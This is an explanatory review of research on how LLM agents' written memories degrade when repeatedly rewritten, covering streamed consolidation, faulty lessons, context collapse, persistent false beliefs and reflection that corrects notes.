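Because a memory can lose many details and remain useful, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how well agents performed with the memory after each stage of rewriting. They tested agents on household tasks (AlfWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and tasks across simulated phone apps (AppWorld). They built the memories with four published methods: CLIN, Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE. In each, a language model turns past trajectories into written lessons and revises them as more trajectories arrive.

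The main comparison was between one-pass and streamed consolidation. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all the trajectories together and writes the lessons once. In streamed consolidation, it reads the same trajectories in batches and updates the lessons after each batch. On AlfWorld, the streamed memory scored 17 to 38 points lower than the one-pass memory. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates, then fell through the hundredth. On WebShop, the success rate with Agent Workflow Memory was 0.64 when the lessons came from 8 examples and 0.20 when they came from 128, no better than with no memory.

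A good starting memory did not prevent the decline. A Qwen model completed 41 of 48 test tasks using ten lessons that GPT-5.4 had written from 768 AlfWorld episodes. After GPT-5-nano had rewritten the lessons 200 times, the same Qwen model completed 22, compared with 19 without memory. Because GPT-5-nano is much weaker than GPT-5.4, this test does not separate the effect of repeated rewriting from the effect of a worse editor.

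Zhang and colleagues also built a test, *ARC-AGI Stream*, in which they could see which experiences belonged together. In each coloured-grid puzzle, the agent has to infer a rule from examples and write a program that applies it. Each puzzle combines one of six ways to select shapes, such as the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring. The agent has one store for raw episodes and another for lessons. At each step it can retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. Under *forced* updates it must consolidate every round and can't carry raw episodes over, whereas in *auto* mode it chooses.

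The best-known result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. After the puzzles and their solutions went through streamed consolidation ten times, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. With a one-pass memory, it solved 18. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the figure and tables show that the success rate was close to this.) Every solution supplied was correct, so bad input can't explain the loss.

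The gap was smaller across ten repeat runs, with streamed memory averaging 55.8% and one-pass memory 70.0%. Even after a single consolidation, then, the average was well below the original 100%. Some of that shortfall may come from the choice of puzzles, since a set chosen for a perfect score is likely to include a few lucky successes.

A larger set gives better evidence. It contains the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its runs without memory.

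| Memory | Mean success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the stream | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first row has the same selection problem, but the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% does not, because both figures come from runs with memory. The first pass lowered the mean by only three points, but its effect on individual puzzles was much larger. GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of them, so to average 55.1% it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The early memory therefore made most puzzles easier but left the model unable to solve a third of them. After ten passes, GPT-5.4 could still solve 20 puzzles, but its success rate on those was down to about 64%.

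These agents followed a fixed update procedure. To see whether more freedom would help, Zhang and colleagues gave four models a coding agent called OpenCode, the largest available reasoning budget, and broad permission to inspect, revise and delete their own memory. They tested each on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
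| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below their scores without memory. Comparing a final score with the best earlier one exaggerates the decline because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If true performance stayed constant across eight checkpoints and the scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score would still average 5.7 points above the last. The falls of 10 and 12 points are therefore weaker evidence of a real decline than the two falls of 22.

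The same caution applies to a wider test of seven memory systems. Every system's score fell from its peak in at least one setting. The largest drop was 50 points, for ACE on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, while LangMem on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5 showed no drop.

Longer prompts are unlikely to be the cause, since padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

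### How individual lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of faulty lesson, and their appendices reproduce many of the actual entries.

The first fault is wrong grouping, in which the model merges experiences that don't belong together. In one forced run, GPT-5.4 received a puzzle where only the shapes inside a frame should remain. The lesson it wrote also included steps to look outside the frame for a shape with the same outline and to mark the centre of the inner shape with the outer one's colour. Matching outlines belongs to a different family of puzzles, and no family uses the combined rule.

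Wrong grouping can also leave the model with a single lesson that it applies to every puzzle. After ten passes over 19 puzzles from all six families, GPT-5.4's memory contained only one entry, an instruction to find a frame, keep what was inside it and hollow out those shapes. The model then tried a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every shape of one colour. Without memory, it wrote a program that was right on all ten test grids, but with memory, its program looked for a frame and failed on all ten.

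The agent could tell the families apart after seeing enough examples. In auto mode it eventually kept raw episodes from all six, but only after 568 examples. Forced updates made it generalise long before that. The agent also drew worse lessons from mixed batches than from batches with one type of task. When developers train a model's weights, by contrast, mixing old and new tasks usually reduces forgetting.

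The second fault is that lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. Early in the AlfWorld run, the memory linked the desk lamp to tasks in which the agent must examine an object under a light. After 200 rewrites, the advice was "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching". Of the 38 entries, 21 opened with some version of this, though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. More useful information had disappeared, such as the fact that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

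A lesson can gain authority even as rewriting makes it less specific. In ExpeL, another memory method, each rule has a vote count that rises when the model edits the rule. The top rule in one run started with 28 votes and gave specific advice about examining one object with another. Repeated edits turned it into a general planning tip, then into advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which would fit any task. By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions of the text.

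The third fault is overfitting, in which a lesson fits the cases the agent has seen but not close variations. An agent repeatedly given puzzles from one family still solved exact repeats but failed on simple changes to them. In a ScienceWorld run, one memory entry contained advice to test "unknown substance B" in a circuit before choosing a box for it. The same test works for any unknown substance, but the lesson names only B. That run covered 15 kinds of task, so overfitting can also happen when tasks are varied. Seeing a narrow range of tasks can also make a lesson too vague. GPT-5-mini saw one puzzle, "recolor the largest object", through 50 rewrites of its memory. Its first lesson mentioned maximum size, but its last referred only to an unspecified numeric attribute.

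To measure how much one bad lesson can matter, the researchers deleted a single entry from a WebShop memory. The entry was an instruction to keep turning pages of search results until a suitable item appeared, with no rule for when to stop. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and GPT-5-mini's from 18 to 23. The researchers ran each condition only once, but page turns fell by more than half with both models, which is consistent with the entry having hurt results by making the agent turn too many pages.

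### Which part of an update does the damage?

A streamed update can lose information in three ways. The model may omit something when it first turns an episode into a lesson, its earlier lessons may distort how it interprets the new episode, or it may damage an existing entry while editing it. Zhang and colleagues isolated each one by changing what the model could see and do. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 forced updates, one puzzle at a time.

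| What the model does at each update | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Sees earlier lessons and may rewrite them | 43.2% |
| Sees earlier lessons but may only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Sees earlier lessons and may add or delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Cannot see earlier lessons and may only add new ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps raw episodes and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 33.4 points. Forbidding rewriting recovers 6.8 of them, and hiding the earlier lessons recovers another 20.0. The remaining 6.6 points are lost by writing a lesson at all. By Zhang and colleagues' own figures, the influence of earlier lessons accounts for about 60% of the gap and rewriting for about 20%, although they call rewriting the most damaging part. Apparently, a model that has already written a lesson about frames is more likely to find frames in the next puzzle.

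The loss from first writing a lesson may be even smaller than 6.6 points, because much of that gap could come from turning code into prose. The raw episodes in the table contained solutions written as program code. When the researchers used raw episodes in plain language instead, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as the 70.0% for lessons written without access to earlier ones.

The effect of rewriting is also the least certain of the three. Forbidding edits raised accuracy by 6.8 points, but the 43.2% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of the same size, and the researchers report no spread for the three middle rows. In the same test with eight puzzles per update, forbidding edits raised accuracy by a similar 8.2 points, so the effect is probably real.

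Hiding earlier lessons from the model helps diagnose the problem but is a poor way to fix it. With eight puzzles per update, hiding them no longer improved accuracy, which at step 200 was 56% with the lessons hidden and 58% with them visible. The model also couldn't avoid duplicates because it couldn't see its memory, so it wrote almost five times as many entries, which eventually overflowed the context window.

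Letting the model delete entries but not edit them looks more practical. Compared with only adding entries, it raised accuracy by 14 points with one puzzle per update and by 10 points with eight. Larger batches also helped. When the model could rewrite freely and consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, its accuracy did not decline steadily, and it scored 59.0% at step 400, compared with 43.2% for single puzzles.

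The researchers also tried to make a damaged memory usable by optimising the solver's prompt. This raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the best prompt worked partly by telling the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it when it conflicted with the examples.

### Sudden collapse

The losses described so far build up over many updates, but a memory can also lose nearly all its content in one. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *context collapse*. In its test of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a model rewrote the full memory at every step. At step 60 the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the memory had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any memory.

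This was a single case study, but something similar happened in one of the AlfWorld runs in *Useful Memories Become Faulty*. In one update, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into a single ten-step routine meant to cover every type of task, cutting the text from 48,506 characters to 1,960. The largest Qwen solver then fell from 37 successes to 24 out of 48, and the smallest fell from 35 to 29. All three solvers still did better than they had without memory.

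In both cases the model could replace the entire store with whatever it wrote next, so one bad summary could ruin the memory. ACE, the system introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering*, doesn't let the model rewrite the whole store. It keeps memory as separate items, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. The model proposes a small set of additions, and ordinary software merges them into the list, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates. This protects against sudden collapse, but items can still be wrong or too narrow, and the list can still get worse, as it did when ACE fell 50 points on AppWorld.

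### Keeping the raw episodes

The simplest alternative to rewriting memory is to keep the past episodes and show them to the model as examples. Zhang and colleagues compared this with other memory methods on AlfWorld, using GPT-5.4-mini and repeating the comparison four times. The agent succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory, 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, 75.3% with ACE and 91.1% with the full set of past episodes.

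The AppWorld results were less one-sided. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE, 70% with the best selection of episodes, 68% without memory and 66% with all the episodes. In these comparisons, a model had first summarised each episode separately, so the episodes were not completely raw. The AlfWorld result therefore supports keeping episodes separate, but it doesn't show that every summary is harmful.

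Old episodes also make it possible to repair a lesson later. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a model could recover the right value after its memory had drifted. A more capable model could recover more from a partly preserved source, but no model could recover a value whose source was gone. For models that answer when they should abstain, a memory that keeps a wrong value without its source can be worse than an empty one, because the model states the error confidently. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping an unchangeable log of raw observations to compare later memories against.

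A preserved log can still mislead an agent. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a false lesson does not change the episodes the agent produced while following it. In the ARC-AGI Stream tests, the episodes came with correct solutions, which a working agent usually won't have.

The other difficulty is space. In the tests with padded prompts, 400 solved puzzles took up about 250,000 tokens. Web tasks are much longer. In Savadikar and colleagues' work, a full history reached 90,000 tokens by step 30, so a context window of a million tokens would hold about eleven of them. Disk storage is cheap, and an agent needs to load only a few episodes at a time. On AlfWorld, an agent given a fixed set of 16 episodes scored 76.8%, about the same as ACE, and one given 64 scored 89.0%. But the agent then has to choose which episodes to load, and it can favour those it has used before.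 Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction, because raw histories grow without limit and are hard to combine into new solutions.

They recommend letting the agent decide when to consolidate. They report in the abstract that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to update. The ten-run results are much less clear. With one puzzle per update, agents with the choice scored 49.0% at step 400, and agents forced to update scored 43.2%. But forced updates did better with eight puzzles per update (47.8% to 39.8%) and with 32 (59.0% to 55.4%). The evidence for keeping episodes and updating less often is therefore stronger than the evidence for trusting the agent's judgement about when to update.

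*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM uses in its own agent products. The system extracts one to three lessons from each episode and merges them into guidelines. A strong model kept improving as it received more guidelines, and the paper concludes that the right amount of memory depends on the model. This is evidence against a general rule that more consolidated memory makes agents worse. It doesn't contradict the streaming results, though, because supplying more guidelines is different from rewriting the same ones hundreds of times. IBM's system also had problems: one guideline backfired even though many lessons supported it, and consolidation dropped the record of where guidelines came from without any warning.

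None of these experiments tested a commercial dreaming product, and the harshest ones used a schedule that such products don't follow. Anthropic's version can consolidate many transcripts in one job, which is closer to the large batches than to 400 single updates. The benchmarks also test memory of procedures that stay correct, such as how to solve a type of puzzle, but much of a personal assistant's memory consists of facts that expire, such as travel plans. An episode that records such facts and is stored unchanged needs a later entry to correct it.

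## Why does a false lesson survive the evidence against it?

An agent can keep a false lesson even when its repeated failures are evidence against it. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied logs of this in *Honest Lying*. In one AlfWorld task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. After failing, it wrote a reflection about a tomato and a microwave, and then 13 more about the same two objects, even though the simulator restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

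### Failure without a diagnosis

The logs come from Reflexion, the method in which an agent writes an account of each failed attempt and reads it before the next one. In AlfWorld, the agent is told only whether an attempt passed or failed. Suppose a failed attempt took 30 steps, any of which could be the mistake. All 30 explanations predict the failure equally well, so by Bayes' rule the failure leaves their relative odds unchanged. The model still has to write an explanation, and it will tend to pick one it already found plausible. If the next attempt also fails, the model can blame another step and keep its advice.

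To find memories that have stopped changing, Dixit and colleagues define the *Reflection Repetition Rate* (RRR):

RRR = reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

Two reflections are near-copies if a text-matching algorithm rates their similarity at 0.85 or more. If an agent writes 14 reflections and 10 of the last 13 are near-copies, the RRR is 10/13, or 0.77. Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen when the RRR is 0.5 or higher. Because the RRR measures only repeated wording, it is also high when the agent keeps repeating a correct lesson. It would miss many false beliefs in an idle loop that constantly rewrites its notes, since a false lesson rephrased every night gets a low score.

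With GPT-3.5-turbo, the agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of 134 AlfWorld environments, and its memory froze in 16 of them. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 environments named the object the agent had to handle. The 121 omissions are not independent, because Dixit and colleagues picked these environments for their repeated reflections, and a copy of a reflection that omits the object omits it too. A reflection can also leave out the object without being wrong about it.

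In a rerun of the 16 environments with the memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved two on the first try. Those two had taken it 7 and 8 trials with its reflections. It did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts.

Dixit and colleagues then replaced the open-ended self-diagnosis with a simple program, which searched the transcript for repeated actions and actions that got the response "Nothing happens", and listed them in the reflection prompt. The share of reflections naming the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Yet the agent solved only 3 of the 16 environments, including the two it could solve with no memory at all.

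A memory can look much better while the agent barely improves. Part of the rise to 86% may also be copying, because the new prompt states the task just above the list of failures. GPT-4o-mini named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections without any fix, yet it also solved only two environments. Confusing a mug with a tomato seems to be a weakness of older models, but repetition was more persistent, with an average RRR of 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini.

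A table in Dixit and colleagues' paper casts doubt on their conclusion that most of the remaining environments are beyond the model's ability. It lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each environment in the original logs, but gives the number solved as zero. The trial counts add up to 121, exactly the number of reflections, which suggests that the agent wrote one after each failure and usually succeeded in the end. If so, it had once solved ten of these environments within ten attempts, despite the bad reflections. The old and new runs may differ in something besides memory.

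Programming problems give the agent more specific feedback, because a unit test shows which check failed. Memory froze in 17% of problems (4 of 23) from HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, compared with 32% in AlfWorld and 82% in WebShop. This fits the idea that vague feedback causes repetition, although the tasks differ in many other ways. Even with unit tests, the agent once wrote nine near-identical reflections about a search function that didn't update its bounds, and never identified which input made it loop forever.

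For these four problems, Dixit and colleagues added the failing check and the error type to the reflection prompt. The agent solved two of the problems before this change and two after it, gaining one and losing another. Average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent happened to solve two problems at the first attempt and so wrote no reflections for them. On the other two, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 for one and 1.00 for the other.

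### Evidence that the model reads but does not use

The program that listed the "Nothing happens" responses added no new information. The model already had those responses in the AlfWorld transcripts but didn't use them as evidence.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, collected 100 AlfWorld cases in which an agent ignored what it had just observed, to find where the error arose. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on a relevant question, such as whether it had already picked up an object. Before acting, the model didn't lean strongly either way. After acting, but before seeing the result, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The observation shifted it only slightly, and on average it still favoured the wrong answer. When the researchers added a plain description of the true situation, the model favoured the correct answer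 and the agents succeeded more often. The researchers selected cases with this fault, so the result doesn't show how common it is, but it does show that lack of ability wasn't the main problem in these cases.

The same thing can happen when an agent rewrites its memory. *KEEPER* (2026) follows a memory that placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance, when the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. One update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. That claim lasted through several more updates, despite repeated observations of an empty pot, before it became vague and disappeared without explicit correction. Meanwhile, the memory's record of the room became wrong again.

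An agent may work out the right answer and still not give it. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognised that the answer to a new problem was 61, but doubled it anyway and answered 122.

In an experiment reported in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), agents heard a falsehood from a source they trusted and acted on it for a simulated week, even though the environment rejected all 5,455 attempts. Agents set up to distrust the source never accepted the claim and made no such attempts. Agents that had formed a false belief themselves wasted 828 actions per run, about as many as the 838 to 993 wasted on the planted one.

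Some evidence also comes from long runs. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with written memory and no assigned goal. The notes were useful overall. When the researchers later gave the agents an hour to move objects onto a high peak, agents with their notes moved 10.3 objects on average, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty notes. But one agent had wrongly noted that its "place" command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. It built some of the shortest towers in the group, and its towers became significantly taller once the researchers erased the belief from its notes.

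This looks like the avoidance trap, since an agent that throws its blocks learns little about placing them. But agents can escape it. Another agent on the island had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, but it later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step.

### How a deleted lesson comes back

A false lesson can return after a person deletes it, through a process that *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls *error reproduction*. In the upload example, the stored rule leads the agent to split its large files, and each split upload leaves an accurate transcript of a success. On a later night, after someone has deleted the rule, the model rereads several of these transcripts and infers the same rule again.

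Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the transcripts remain, along with any other lessons the model has drawn from them. Checking the transcripts for errors won't help, since everything in them happened. They don't show that the agent split the files because of a rule rather than because the server required it. Finding and removing everything derived from a bad entry requires provenance, a record of what each entry was based on.

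For a single reflection, the paper breaks the chance of reproduction into three factors:

q × α × η

Here q is the probability that the model reads an episode produced under a bad lesson, α is the probability that it then writes another bad lesson, and η is the probability that the software stores it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance that another bad lesson is stored on any one night is their product, 0.18. If the factors stayed fixed and the nights were independent, this would happen at least once in 20 nights with probability 0.98. Reducing any factor to zero would prevent it. For example, keeping affected episodes out of reflection would make q zero. The product is not a growth rate, and the paper does not claim that errors must multiply.

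### Storing episodes, lessons or both

The paper's remedy, *Anti-Persistence*, is to stop storing lessons. The agent keeps only past episodes and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves a few similar episodes and either uses them as they are or has the model turn them into temporary advice. The advice can be action patterns from successful attempts, a higher-level plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses the option that has worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried and a small penalty for an extra model call. After the task, it discards the advice and keeps the new episode.

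The researchers compared this with three permanent memories, which stored episodes, lessons, or both. After each agent had gone through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they froze its memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The agent without memory is ReAct, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Episodes | Lessons | Both | Episodes, with temporary advice |
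| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Scout, AlfWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, AlfWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
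| Gemma-4-31B, AlfWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine settings, and both exceptions involve Gemma-4. On ScienceWorld, storing both kinds of memory scored 56.3%, while Anti-Persistence scored 54.1%. On AlfWorld, Reflexion scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence scored 97.3%. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

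Despite the paper's title, agents with permanent memories did better than agents with no memory in 26 of the 27 results. The exception was Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld with both episodes and lessons. The title fits a narrower finding that agents with both did worse than agents with episodes alone in seven of the nine settings.

A more direct comparison keeps the Anti-Persistence method and changes only whether the advice is stored or discarded afterwards. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success by 28.0 points on AlfWorld and 12.3 on WebShop, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 3.3 and 6.7 points. This is good evidence that stored lessons can hurt performance, especially with a weaker model.

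A drop in success after lessons are added is only weak evidence that errors reproduce, because a stored lesson can hurt without ever producing another. It may not suit the next task, or it may take up context that a useful episode would have filled. In one WebShop test, GPT-5.5 selected the lessons worth keeping, and the researchers added these to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set. Success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Because the lessons never changed, reproduction can't explain the drop. The same filter raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that had only lessons.

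The paper also used 30 AppWorld tasks to test the immediate effect of false content. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of them with no stored skills, 40% with useful skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between wrong skills and none is one task.

In an appendix, the researchers test whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons by tracing which lessons came from which episodes. They flag a lesson as harmful if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But if an agent retrieves certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks, those lessons and their descendants will look harmful even if they are correct. The appendix doesn't give the number of lessons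 in each group, and the researchers did not check the totals against the underlying logs.

The mechanism is plausible, and each step can clearly happen, but the evidence that the whole process happens often is only correlational. To test it directly, researchers could plant a false lesson, let the agent act on it, and delete it. They could then compare how often the lesson reappears with how often it arises in runs where it was never planted.

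### Copying mistakes from raw episodes

Anti-Persistence still allows mistakes to carry over through stored episodes, and an older experiment shows that this matters. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store past tasks with their outputs and use similar ones as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call *experience-following*. This helps when the stored output is right, but if it is wrong, the agent can repeat the mistake in new tasks even without a written lesson.

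They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned short driving routes, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The table shows success rates in percent under different rules for adding episodes to memory.

| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the starting episodes | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
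| Every new episode | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Episodes that match the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing new, though only slightly worse for network attacks. Using the language model's approval nearly doubled accuracy on medical records but lowered it for driving, so a model's judgement of its own work can help or harm.

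To check whether bad examples caused the losses, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved episodes but replaced each stored route with the correct one. The corrected version immediately did better than the original. The gap grew over successive tasks when the agent had stored everything or whatever a model approved, but it shrank and eventually closed when the agent had stored only accurate routes. This is stronger evidence than the lesson-tracing appendix because the researchers changed the suspected cause while keeping the choice of examples fixed.

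The quality of the check also matters for deletion. Removing episodes with a poor track record raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.33% to 67.67% when the track record was based on correct answers, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% when it was based on a language model's judgments. The benchmarks in *More Memory, Worse Agents* also supplied the true outcome of every episode, so its results may not carry over to agents that have to guess the outcome.

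### Facts that used to be true

A lesson can also become false when the world changes. Ordinary search won't filter it out, because an outdated memory can still be highly relevant to the question (*PACMI*, 2026). A user's old address is as relevant to a question about commuting as the new one.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a rule reverses without warning. An agent had to choose the right tool for each task, and after a stable period the right tool changed. During the reversal, an agent that kept every memory entry active did worse than an agent with no memory, succeeding 21.0% of the time compared with 30.9%.

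Keeping only the latest entry on each subject also gave 21.0%. In this test, that method saved only successful experiences, so the old tool stayed in memory until the agent succeeded with another one. The agent was unlikely to do that while it followed the memory.

TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, succeeded 95.0% of the time. It labels each memory with its subject and counts how often later outcomes support it (s) or contradict it (f). It then estimates how likely the memory is to be valid:

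(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

If this score falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, TEPA moves the memory to an archive that the agent doesn't normally search. This rule alone would be very slow, since a tool with 20 past successes would need 49 failures before TEPA archived it. TEPA therefore also archives a memory if fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes were successes. Without this second rule, a long record of being right can protect a belief well after it has become wrong, which is also a danger with the vote counts and proof counts in other memory systems.

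These figures come from scripted programs that stand in for a language model and follow their memory mechanically. They don't measure how closely a real model would follow its memory. In a separate test, DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58.3% when every entry stayed active and 89.0% with TEPA. Keeping only the latest entry also gave 89.0%, because the new facts were stated directly and the agent didn't have to infer them from failures. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored lower than keeping every entry active, 4.0% compared with 8.0%. With the longest histories, TEPA scored 0% and keeping every entry active scored 35.0%.

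TEPA also needs to recognise when two memories concern the same subject, which is often not obvious in everyday conversation. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second statement doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about commuting. They wrote 400 scenarios of this kind and hid each pair of statements in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. For each scenario, they asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new situation.

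The best model tested got 55.2% right. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often found the newer statement but failed to act on it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes similar cases, where an agent acknowledged an updated preference but still let the old one influence its recommendation. A dreaming job that replaces contradicted entries with the latest value could easily miss the cyclist's broken leg, because the two entries don't explicitly contradict each other.

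## When does reflection correct mistakes?

Reflection is most likely to correct a mistake when the model can compare its notes with something it didn't write, such as a correct answer, a test result or the raw record of what happened. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, which covers tests of Claude models on database questions, a video game and large collections of documents. Memory helped in most of these tests, but the tests varied a great deal in what the agents could check their notes against.

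### Notes written after seeing the correct answer

The database questions come from Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), a benchmark for agents that should improve over a series of tasks. An agent queries a database to answer a question, receives the correct answer, and may then write a note for later questions. Each question starts a new session, and only the notes carry over. According to the Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, memory raised the mean reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.564 to about 0.82 for the older Opus 5.

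These gains are large, but the conditions are nearly ideal. The agent always learns whether it was right, and the next question soon tests any rule it has written down. An idle agent usually has neither of these checks. The agent also writes its notes while it works, so the scores measure note-taking during tasks, not reflection between them.

Even when the models were given the answers, some used them much better than others. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 kept one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model whose entries mostly gave a rule and how the model had verified it.

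Sonnet 4.6 often didn't open its memory files, and prompting it to read them first and test its hypotheses nearly doubled its score. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to be told that a memory folder existed. More specific instructions could do harm. When Anthropic told these two models to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. This is probably because a confirmed answer identifies a way of reading the database that works, while a failure only rules one out.

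### Correcting a note from the raw record

Anthropic also gave Claude models a memory folder while they played *Pokémon Red*, a game in which the player crosses a large map and wins badges. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5 had won four badges with nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file of goals and plans.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character, and these files went out of date as the game changed. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Fable 5 saved only what the screen didn't show. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of memory, because Fable 5 is far more capable and would probably have played better whatever notes it kept.

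Some of Fable 5's own notes were also based on little evidence. After seven balls failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, the agent changed the timing of its button presses and caught one immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the timing whenever three or more balls fail, though one catch could easily be luck. The rule will also tend to look right even if timing makes no difference, since an agent that follows it and keeps throwing balls will usually catch something soon afterwards.

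The game did provide a test of dreaming itself. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross the Mt. Moon cave system from its western entrance to its eastern exit. Near the entrance, a one-way ledge drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude wrongly noted that the Pokémon Center, a building it used as a landmark, stood east of the mountain. When it left the building, it recorded Mt. Moon as finished and soon fell off the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west. With the wrong location in memory, it fell three times, retreated to an earlier city and never reached Cerulean.

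Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the error. The model compared the notes with the session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, Claude walked straight back to Mt. Moon and then reached Cerulean.

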